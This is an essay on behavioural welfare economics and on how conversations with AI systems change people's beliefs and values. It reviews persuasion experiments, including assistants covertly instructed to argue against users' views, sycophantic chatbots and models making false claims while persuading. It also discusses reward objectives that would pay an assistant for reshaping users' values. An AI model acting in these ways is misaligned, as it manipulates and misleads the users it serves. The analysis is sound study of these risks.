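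Goldin and Reck suggest learning about followers by weakening the frame. Suppose that, with a simpler form, 76 percent of employees enrol under automatic enrolment and 56 percent when they have to sign up. Now 80 percent choose consistently, 20 points more than before. Voluntary enrolment has risen by only 6 points, so 30 percent of the newly consistent employees prefer to enrol, compared with 83 percent of those who were consistent all along. An employer who assumed that both groups had the same preferences would have greatly overestimated how many of the newly consistent employees wanted to enrol.

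The formula can also be applied to the disease problem, where 72 percent of students chose the sure programme under one wording and 22 percent under the other. If no student would have chosen the sure programme only under the second wording, half would have chosen the same programme under both, and 44 percent of that half preferred the sure one. The other students, whose choice depended on the wording, may have had no underlying preference. Goldin and Reck accept that an economist who takes this view of inconsistent people should stop at the result for consistent ones.

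### Working back from a theory of mistakes

An economist who knows how a frame misleads people may be able to reverse its effect. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one ranking of the options that reflects her welfare, and that some mental process distorts it. Their theory of the process specifies every ranking she might display for each welfare ranking she might have. The economist then keeps only the welfare rankings that could have produced all her observed choices.

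Cakes can illustrate one of their examples. A café lists apple cake, brownies and cheesecake in alphabetical order. On Mondays a customer takes cheesecake if there is any and apple cake otherwise. On Fridays he takes apple cake if there is any and cheesecake otherwise. Bernheim and Rangel's rule cannot rank apple cake and cheesecake.

But suppose he satisfices, which means he reads down the list and takes the first cake that is good enough, or goes back for the best one if none is good enough. On Mondays he passes over the apple cake and takes the cheesecake, so he must like cheesecake more. On Fridays his standards are lower, and he stops at the apple cake. So cheesecake is better for him, even though he often takes the apple cake.

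A theory of mistakes can even imply that someone prefers one option to another that she always ranks above it. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone ranks four options twice, once as c, b, a, d and once as d, b, a, c. She puts b above a both times, so Bernheim and Rangel would count b as better. Rubinstein and Salant suppose that whenever she reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Her true ranking could then be c, a, b, d, in which case she swapped the middle two options in her first report and reversed the whole list in her second. Under this theory, no ranking with b above a could have produced both reports.

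Even when choices are consistent, inferring preferences from them requires some theory of how the person chose. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes someone who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and takes the one on top. An observer who assumed that he had read both files would conclude that he preferred the first candidate.

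Small differences between theories can determine whether a well-meaning sender can help at all. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2015) ask what the sender must know to choose the best frame. Suppose the café's customer always finds his two favourite cakes good enough, and his standards never vary. He will take whichever of the two comes first on the list, so no record of his choices can show which he likes better or which order would suit him. Similarly, if an employee always accepts the default, nobody can learn from her choices whether automatic enrolment is good for her.

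Preferences are easier to recover for an online shopper who sees two of four products on the first page of results and turns to the second page only if neither is in stock. An observer who watches what she buys as stock varies can learn how she ranks the products on each page. For example, she might prefer A to B and C to D when A and B are on the first page, and A to D and C to B when A and D are on the first page. Then A and C are both better for her than B and D, so the website should show A and C first, even if it doesn't know which of the two she likes more.

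Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal the best frame only if enough data would also reveal the person's full ranking of the options, even though the sender may not need to learn all of it. Under some theories, the sender may have to observe her under as many frames as there are possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and about 3.6 million for ten. These results assume that the sender already knows which theory describes her.

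### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to trying to recover people's underlying preferences by correcting for their mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, economists attribute inconsistencies to the shell without explaining how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

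In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median value of a coffee mug was $7.12 among students who had just received one and were asked to sell it, and $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the difference seems to be a mistake. But it does not show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low, and better reasoning might not produce a single correct price.

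Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who takes more cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner's abilities don't imply that the position of the cake would stop mattering to him. Joe may know everything relevant about cream cake and make no error of logic, and still find it more tempting when it is in front of him.

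They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. An economist can rank these tariffs by price without guessing customers' hidden preferences, but no such ranking exists for choices between a mug and money, or between cream cake and an apple.

The objection applies directly to Rubinstein and Salant's method, which starts from a hidden welfare ranking. It also applies to Goldin and Reck's estimates for employees who follow the default, since these assign each employee a preference that their choices do not show.

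Sugden's alternative does not need consistent preferences. Thoma (2020) explains that it ranks only the sets of options open to a person, rather than ranking outcomes by how well they serve her interests. Sugden (2021) defends putting opportunity before welfare in a response to critics of his 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*. By this standard, a right to return goods helps a shopper because it gives her another option, whichever of her valuations is correct. By the same standard, automatic and voluntary enrolment are equally good if joining and leaving are equally easy.

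But a standard based only on options is little help in evaluating many preference-changing messages. After the prosecutor's speech, the judge can still convict or acquit. If the speech harms her, it does so by changing which verdict she prefers.

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and sets out some limitations of judging by opportunity. One defence was already part of the approach Bernheim developed with Rangel. As he had explained in earlier work, that approach defines welfare directly by choice rather than by well-being or underlying objectives, so an economist does not need to find an inner rational agent. If students would choose a mug over $5 when they own the mug, but would choose the money when they do not, Bernheim and Rangel decline to rank the mug against $5.

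This answer defends the basic rule well. It also covers the exclusion of choices that rest on a misunderstanding, because whether someone knew what her options were is a question of fact. Thoma likewise argues, in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism, which therefore gives too little reason to adopt his more radical proposal. But defended this way, the framework gives no answer in the disputed cases, which is why Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful".

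### When the message changes the person for good

All these methods suit a frame that affects a person's choice without changing her preferences. Suppose the employer replaces automatic enrolment with a rousing seminar on saving. Of the employees who attend, 90 percent enrol, compared with 50 percent of those who don't. Goldin and Reck's formula again gives 83 percent, which is still the right figure for employees whose choice the seminar would not change.

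But suppose the seminar gives the other 40 percent a lasting wish to save. Then 90 percent of those who attended prefer to enrol, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. The share of employees who prefer to enrol now depends on who attended, so it no longer makes sense to ask what share "really" does. The assumption that the frame does not change preferences is false in this case, but the enrolment figures are the same as when it is true.

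An economist could test whether the seminar had a temporary or lasting effect by offering everyone the same choice again a year later, with no default and no reminder of the seminar. If the gap between the two groups closed, the seminar probably worked like a temporary frame. If the gap remained, the seminar may have changed what people want, though it may also have taught them something about pensions that they remembered.

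Knowing that the change is permanent would not make the other methods work. Rubinstein and Salant's approach requires a fixed ranking that the message distorts, but here the message has replaced the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel could treat the time of choice as a frame, but their rule gives no answer if the employee's choices before and after the seminar conflict. Excluding one set of choices means choosing either the earlier or the later tastes as the welfare benchmark.

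Lasting change can mislead an economist even when every choice agrees. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, study people whose own actions change their frame, as when someone's aspirations rise with his spending. Suppose a man's satisfaction depends on how he lives and what he has come to expect:

| | Modest expectations | High expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Modest life | 8 | 2 |
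| Lavish life | 10 | 5 |

He prefers the lavish life whatever he expects, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks it higher. He starts with modest expectations and takes up the lavish life to raise his satisfaction from 8 to 10. His expectations then rise, and his satisfaction falls to 5. Going back to a modest life would give him only 2 until his expectations fell again, so he keeps living lavishly. If he had foreseen the effect on his expectations, he would have compared 8 with 5 and stayed with the modest life.

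The comparison again needs a common scale of satisfaction. Dalton and Ghosal openly assume one, but choices alone cannot establish it. They conclude that policies that only alter frames have limited scope, and that helping people foresee how their actions will change them would generally be better.

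## What do conversations with AI systems change in people?

Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments in which people talk with an AI chatbot and then report their opinions. Most of these experiments measure support for a policy or a candidate, which is a derived preference. Suppose a voter values the benefits of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) at 10, and the harm at 20 if the payment leads many people to stop working. She thinks that harm is 60 percent likely, so the policy is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 to her, and she opposes it. A chatbot could win her over with evidence that lowers the probability to 40 percent, which raises the total to 10 − 8 = 2. It could also persuade her to value the benefits at 14 without changing her beliefs, which gives 14 − 12 = 2. She would report the same level of support in both cases. A study is therefore good evidence that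 values changed only if a change in beliefs alone would have produced a different result.

### Political opinions

The largest of these experiments tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 language models to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people who talked with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards its position, and those who talked with GPT-4.5 moved 10.5. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points.

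Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model's strategy at random. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an average shift of 8.3 points, while telling it to give facts and evidence produced 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging, also did worse. Personalising the model with information about the participant added only 0.4 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among models that their developers had fully trained.

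This is what one would expect if the conversations worked by changing beliefs, but they may have changed other things too. Someone who has just read 25 claims about what a policy costs will probably be thinking about cost, and in Conlon's experiment with coins and boxes, people gave a feature more weight when it was named, even when they learned nothing new. The poor performance of moral reframing is also only weak evidence that values are hard to change, because that strategy argues that the policy serves values the listener already holds.

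The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When told to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78 percent accuracy under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not change opinions any more than it did without that instruction.

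If these effects were changes in belief, they were probably not Bayesian. A listener who knows that she is talking to an advocate should expect one-sided evidence and discount it. People might all have underestimated the case for one side of a single issue, but they are unlikely to have underestimated whichever side the chatbot took across 707 issues balanced between left and right. More likely they discounted the evidence too little, like the participants who trusted advisers who stood to gain from high guesses about a jar of coins.

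The results in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) fit a change in beliefs. Here too, models persuaded with facts and evidence more than with psychological techniques. In the American experiment, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, over 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. On a 100-point scale, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. A chatbot that agreed with the voter had little effect, perhaps because she had heard its arguments before or her support was already near the top of the scale. According to a commentary on the experiments, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conversations about policy worked better than conversations about the candidate's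 personality, and about a third of the effect remained after a month.

Chatbots can also affect what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found sizable effects on signing real petitions and giving money to charity. Like a judge's verdict, a signature could result from a change in beliefs or in preferences.

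### Persuasion in everyday use

Outside experiments, people seldom ask a chatbot to argue with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified assistant, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

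Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Four in ten participants with the modified assistant never saw it mention basic income, but even among those it did argue with, the estimated effect was only 0.07. Users of the modified assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

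Velez and colleagues measured opinion with three questions that mix beliefs with values. Two asked about support for a basic income, in general and at $1,500 a month. The third asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is closer to a value. The voter in the opening example might agree throughout that everyone should have this guarantee and change her mind only about whether a basic income would work. We can't tell from a shift in the average of the three answers whether her answer to the third changed.

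### Moral judgements

Moral dilemmas leave people fewer facts to learn, because the story usually states them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people's judgements follow ChatGPT's advice even when it gives no argument. Even a recommendation without an argument is evidence to someone who trusts the adviser. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as human social pressure, while those without reasons were less effective. In interviews, many participants who had received reasons said the AI had access to humanity's ethical norms and was free from emotional bias. They may have treated it as an expert on a question with a right answer.

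In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged dilemmas about killing one person to save several, either by switching a runaway trolley to another track or by pushing someone off a footbridge. More than 30 percent reversed their judgement after reading a model's counterargument. These reversals don't show whether the participants' principles changed or whether they deferred to an argument that seemed good enough.

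Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to measuring the principles themselves. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, which holds that people must follow certain moral rules, and another to argue from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again.

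The researchers scored the answers by a method called process dissociation. It compares dilemmas in which a harmful act would do more good than harm with dilemmas in which it would not. If a person rejects a share R₁ of the harmful acts in the first kind and R₂ in the second, her scores are

U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ / (1 − U),

where U is her utilitarian inclination and D her deontological one. Someone who rejects 50 percent of the first kind and 90 percent of the second scores 0.4 for U and 0.83 for D. If she later rejects only 30 percent of the first kind, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75.

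Each version of GPT-4o raised only the inclination it argued for. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination.

Factual learning alone would not easily produce this result, since the dilemmas state what will happen. But a participant may have doubted that killing one person would really save five, and the utilitarian version could have persuaded her to believe it. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered a verdict on each one without adopting a principle. Lyu and colleagues report that in their second experiment the shift carried over to opinions on contested social policies. Memory alone would not easily explain that, although opinions on policy also depend on beliefs.

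An experiment in Hong Kong leaves more room for a belief explanation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed some of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that ran on the Doubao model. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the control condition the chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs. These are the average ratings for the 26 people whose ratings and follow-up answers covered every condition:

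| | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The description of each act, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, was only one sentence long. To encourage leniency, the chatbot's instructions suggested mentioning the pressures on the person and what they might not have known. To encourage strictness, the instructions suggested mentioning foreseeable harm and the number of people affected. A participant who imagined the manager under pressure could lower her rating without disapproving of nepotism any less.

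Ratings of how much punishment the person deserved did not consistently change to match. Either a softer standard or a milder view of the act should have lowered them, so participants may have changed little beyond the particular judgement they had discussed. After two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, so some of the lasting change towards leniency may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale.

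### Values measured directly

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked people about their values instead of inferring them from opinions. They had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

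After each dilemma, participants read 19 short portraits of people with different priorities and rated how much each one resembled them, from 1 to 6. Their score was the average rating for personal values, such as success and independence, minus the average for social values, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. Compared with reading the summary, talking with a model raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Nearly all of the change came from higher ratings for values such as success and power. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared.

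This is the hardest of these results to attribute to beliefs about the world, because the portraits contain no information about the dilemma. Participants' beliefs about themselves might still explain it, but a temporary change in decision weight, like the one Conlon's messages produced, fits better. A participant who has just discussed the case for taking a better job may conclude that she is more ambitious than she thought, but she probably wouldn't unlearn that within one more task.

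The conversations in the study took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may account for part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues also did not score which course of action people recommended, so the study doesn't show whether the shift changed their advice.

### How long the changes last

Several of the experiments tested people again later. In one of these, a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, 2,922 participants discussed social media with an assistant that presented it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations.

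| Study | What it measured | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with political positions | One month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Deontological inclination | Two weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Utilitarian inclination | Two weeks | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personal versus social values | One task | None detected |

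A lasting effect may come from remembered facts rather than changed values. Of the effects in this set, the one on the most direct measure of values faded fastest.

Psychologists generally use "values" to mean goals that guide a person across many situations, and Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that a person's ranking of these goals changes slowly, over years. To show that an assistant had formed a value in someone, a study would have to find the change in unfamiliar situations, long after the conversation and without the assistant's help. No experiment discussed here has done that. Velez and colleagues followed people through eight weeks of repeated exposure, but they tracked opinion on a single policy and found no clear sign that the effect grew. Lasting change may still be possible, since Rahman and colleagues mention an older 30-minute exercise that openly targeted particular values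 and had effects researchers could still detect four weeks later.

### Users who ask for a verdict

Many people bring their quarrels to a chatbot, and it may take their side. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives. The paper reports that sycophantic replies made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI.

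A change of belief alone could explain the first of these effects. If a chatbot convinces someone that her friend started the quarrel, she will see less reason to apologise, however much she values apologising when she is at fault. Some of the difference may also come from criticism rather than flattery, because the non-sycophantic chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

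In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper distinguishes three ways an assistant can disempower someone. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her view of reality. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, which distorts her value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, which distorts her action.

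A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that potential exists when the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the rates of severe potential in the table below and puts milder forms at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The last column counts conversations with signs of actual distortion.

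| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

(The last figure can exceed the one beside it because the researchers also looked for such signs in moderate cases.)

About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software. Users typically asked questions such as "am I wrong", the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average.

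Beliefs and values are hard to separate in conversations with AI systems. Calling someone a narcissist is partly a claim about how he behaves and partly a judgement of him, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that character judgements can fit either category. A user who leaves her partner after an AI system calls him a narcissist may have the same values as before but a new, false belief about him.

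The empty cell in the table is also only weak evidence that assistants don't change users' values. The researchers could recognise a distorted value judgement only if the user showed regret or resentment in the same conversation, and they warn that many people would never say so or would not notice. Someone whose values had really changed would judge the assistant's advice by her new values and probably approve of it, like Pettigrew's reluctant adopter. Looking for regret can therefore identify cases where an assistant overrode a user's values, but will probably miss cases where it changed them.

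## Can information design describe an assistant and a user who is still forming values?

Some researchers have applied Bayesian persuasion to ordinary language by having language models play both the sender and the receiver. To do this, they had to decide what counts as the state and what the receiver wants.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a standard example about recommendation letters. A third of a professor's students are strong. A recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student, loses 1 from hiring a weak one and gets 0 from hiring nobody, while the professor gains 1 whenever a student gets a job. The professor does best by using the prosecutor's method, which here means recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Two-thirds of the students then get jobs.

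In the version for language models, the state is a written description of the student and the message is a full letter. The payoffs are the same fixed numbers as before. Li and colleagues imitate commitment by including the professor's letter-writing instructions in the recruiter's prompt. Their program searches for the best style instructions, such as to use a positive tone. If the recruiter hires more people after positive letters, the tone may have conveyed something about the students, or it may have made the recruiter more willing to take a risk. With fixed payoffs, the extra hires can appear in the model only as a response to information or as a mistake.

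*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tests persuasion on claims from online debates and similar sources. The receiver picks one of seven stances, from strongly opposing a claim to strongly supporting it, and a fixed loss function measures how badly each stance fits the true state. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model tested, moved a small Llama model by 0.23 points in one round of argument and 1.27 points in three. It moved a similarly sized Mistral model by 1.48 and 1.81 points.

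Under the loss function, each claim has a true state that determines the best stance. This is a better fit for the claim that a policy would reduce crime than for the claim that the policy is fair, because two people with the same beliefs could reasonably disagree about fairness. Cheng and You accept that language can work by "shaping beliefs or preferences", though they found that the models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact. Both papers measure how language models respond to persuasion, and Li and colleagues warn that such simulations may not carry over to people.

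### Two careers

Suppose a graduate asks an assistant to help her choose between two careers. Career A scores 8 for income and 3 for service to others, and career B scores 4 for income and 8 for service. If she puts a weight of w on service and 1 − w on income, the careers are worth

- A: 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w
- B: 4(1 − w) + 8w = 4 + 4w

B is better for her when w is above 4/9.

| | Weight on service 0.3 | Weight on service 0.7 |
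|---|---|---|
| Career A | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Career B | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Suppose first that her weight is a fact she doesn't know. It is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the assistant can find out which by asking about her past choices. Without help, she acts on the average, 0.5, and chooses career B, which is worth 6.0 to her on average. If the assistant tells her the true weight, she picks the right career in either case, which is worth 6.65 on average.

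An assistant whose operator profits from career A can do better for the operator by revealing less. It says "income seems to matter a lot to you" to every user with a weight of 0.3 and to 57 percent of those with a weight of 0.7. A user who knows this policy and hears that message expects her weight to be 4/9, which makes her indifferent, and by the usual convention she takes A. The other users learn that their weight is 0.7 and take B. So 78 percent take A, and no signal can raise that share. The expected weights average 0.78 × 0.44 + 0.22 × 0.7, or 0.5, as Bayes plausibility requires. Users average 6.0 with or without the assistant, so like the judge after the prosecutor's investigation, they are no better off.

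Now suppose the graduate has no weight yet and the conversation gives her one. She settles on 0.3 if the assistant starts with rent and student loans, and on 0.7 if it starts with people she admires. A beats B by 1.3 points at the lower weight, and B beats A by 2.3 at the higher one. The assistant can lead every such user to A, or every one to B, because a push in one direction need not come with a chance of a push in the other. She will be satisfied with either choice, so asking her afterwards will not reveal a mistake.

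Comparing her satisfaction across different weights raises a further problem. Her best career is worth 5.8 to her at a weight of 4/9, but 8 at a weight of 0, where only income counts, or 1, where only service counts. This is why learning her weight helps her when it is an unknown fact. But if the assistant can set the weight and is scored on her satisfaction, it would do best by making her care only about income or only about service, and both would earn it the same score.

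### Rewards that the assistant can change

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The usual mathematical model has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule T for how actions change the state, and one reward function R that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace R with a family of reward functions R_θ. The label θ stands for the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can now change θ as well as the world:

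T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

For the graduate, θ is the weight she gives to service. The framework can describe both versions of the career example, but it does not distinguish between them, because a change of belief and a change of taste are both changes in θ. It also does not require the average θ to stay the same.

Once θ can vary, one step may have several scores. If a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can simply use it. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts. They compare eight answers:

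| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's own at each moment | Rewards moving her to values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those she holds at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial | Those she holds at the start | Can lock her into old values |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held over time without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
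| Constrained real-time | Her own at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Her evaluation of the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

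Carroll and colleagues illustrate the real-time objective with a man called Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Under the final objective, the first −100 would not count. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the common way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They suggest this may be one reason chatbots flatter people.

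Scoring everything by the person's initial values can still reward the system for changing them, if the change is part of getting what the person wants now. This scoring seems safer because the system gains nothing from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. By his initial values, the assistant should talk him into becoming a poet and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

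Making the system plan fewer steps ahead does not reliably help either. Bob would be safe from a system that planned only two steps, but a system can gain from clickbait in a single step. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait, because it eventually makes users lose trust in the recommendations.

Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. It then discards any policy that another permitted one improves on. Suppose the graduate would take career B without the assistant, and could come to hold any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Leading her to A is worse than inaction at every weight above 4/9, so ParetoUD forbids it. The assistant may tell her about a third career with an income of 5 and a service score of 9, because that is better than B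 at any weight. But she asked for help with a trade-off, which her possible future selves would judge differently.

The designer cannot make the choice from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a system that coaches Bob in a sport he hates at first and then loves, and few people would object to the −100 in that case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

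### Removing the incentive to influence

Another approach lets the assistant affect the user's values but gives it no credit for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants from it and easy to do harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. If Z is the delicate part, an ordinary system chooses its action a to maximise U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is how Z turns out after that action. Under a path-specific objective, it maximises

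U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is how Z would have turned out after some default action ā. Any benefit that comes through a change in Z drops out of the score.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score the short way as if the person were still standing there, and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

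For the graduate, this would mean scoring the assistant as if her weight stayed at 0.5. The assistant would score 6.0 for career B and 5.5 for career A, and it would gain nothing extra by making her care only about income. This removes the reward for making her values one-sided, which exists when the assistant's score depends on the weights it creates.

The path-specific objective does not stop her weight from changing. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system whose users, by assumption, grow more interested in whatever they are shown. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, and preferences shifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues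 suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions. The preferences of a graduate who has never thought about how much service matters to her are probably much less stable.

The method also needs a default action and a decision about what to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical question. It has little to offer a user who wants help working out what she values. Helping her means changing the delicate part, so the objective does not reward the assistant for doing it well.

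### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should not target the user's preferences. They accept preferences as a guide in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality. When someone's preferences change through learning, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But when her values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, the new values are no better informed than the old ones, so this standard does not settle which the assistant should serve.

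Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to judge a general-purpose assistant by what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's values. When she faces a hard choice because the options are not clearly comparable, it helps her make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. It lets her values grow through acceptable kinds of reflection and exploration, and doesn't manipulate them. They think existing training already works partly like this, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge them against standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than reporting what they personally want.

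This proposal fits the graduate's request better than any objective that requires a number for her satisfaction. The assistant can still help her, for example by explaining what each career involves and asking what she makes of it. But the proposal depends on distinguishing acceptable changes of value from manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found no obvious way to do that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves offer no definitive criteria and think society will have to decide on them collectively. A majority's idea of a good assistant could also include a view of the good life, for instance that a sensible adviser always mentions the pension.

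### What developers promise

Some of the rules that developers publish for their models' behaviour concern steering. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

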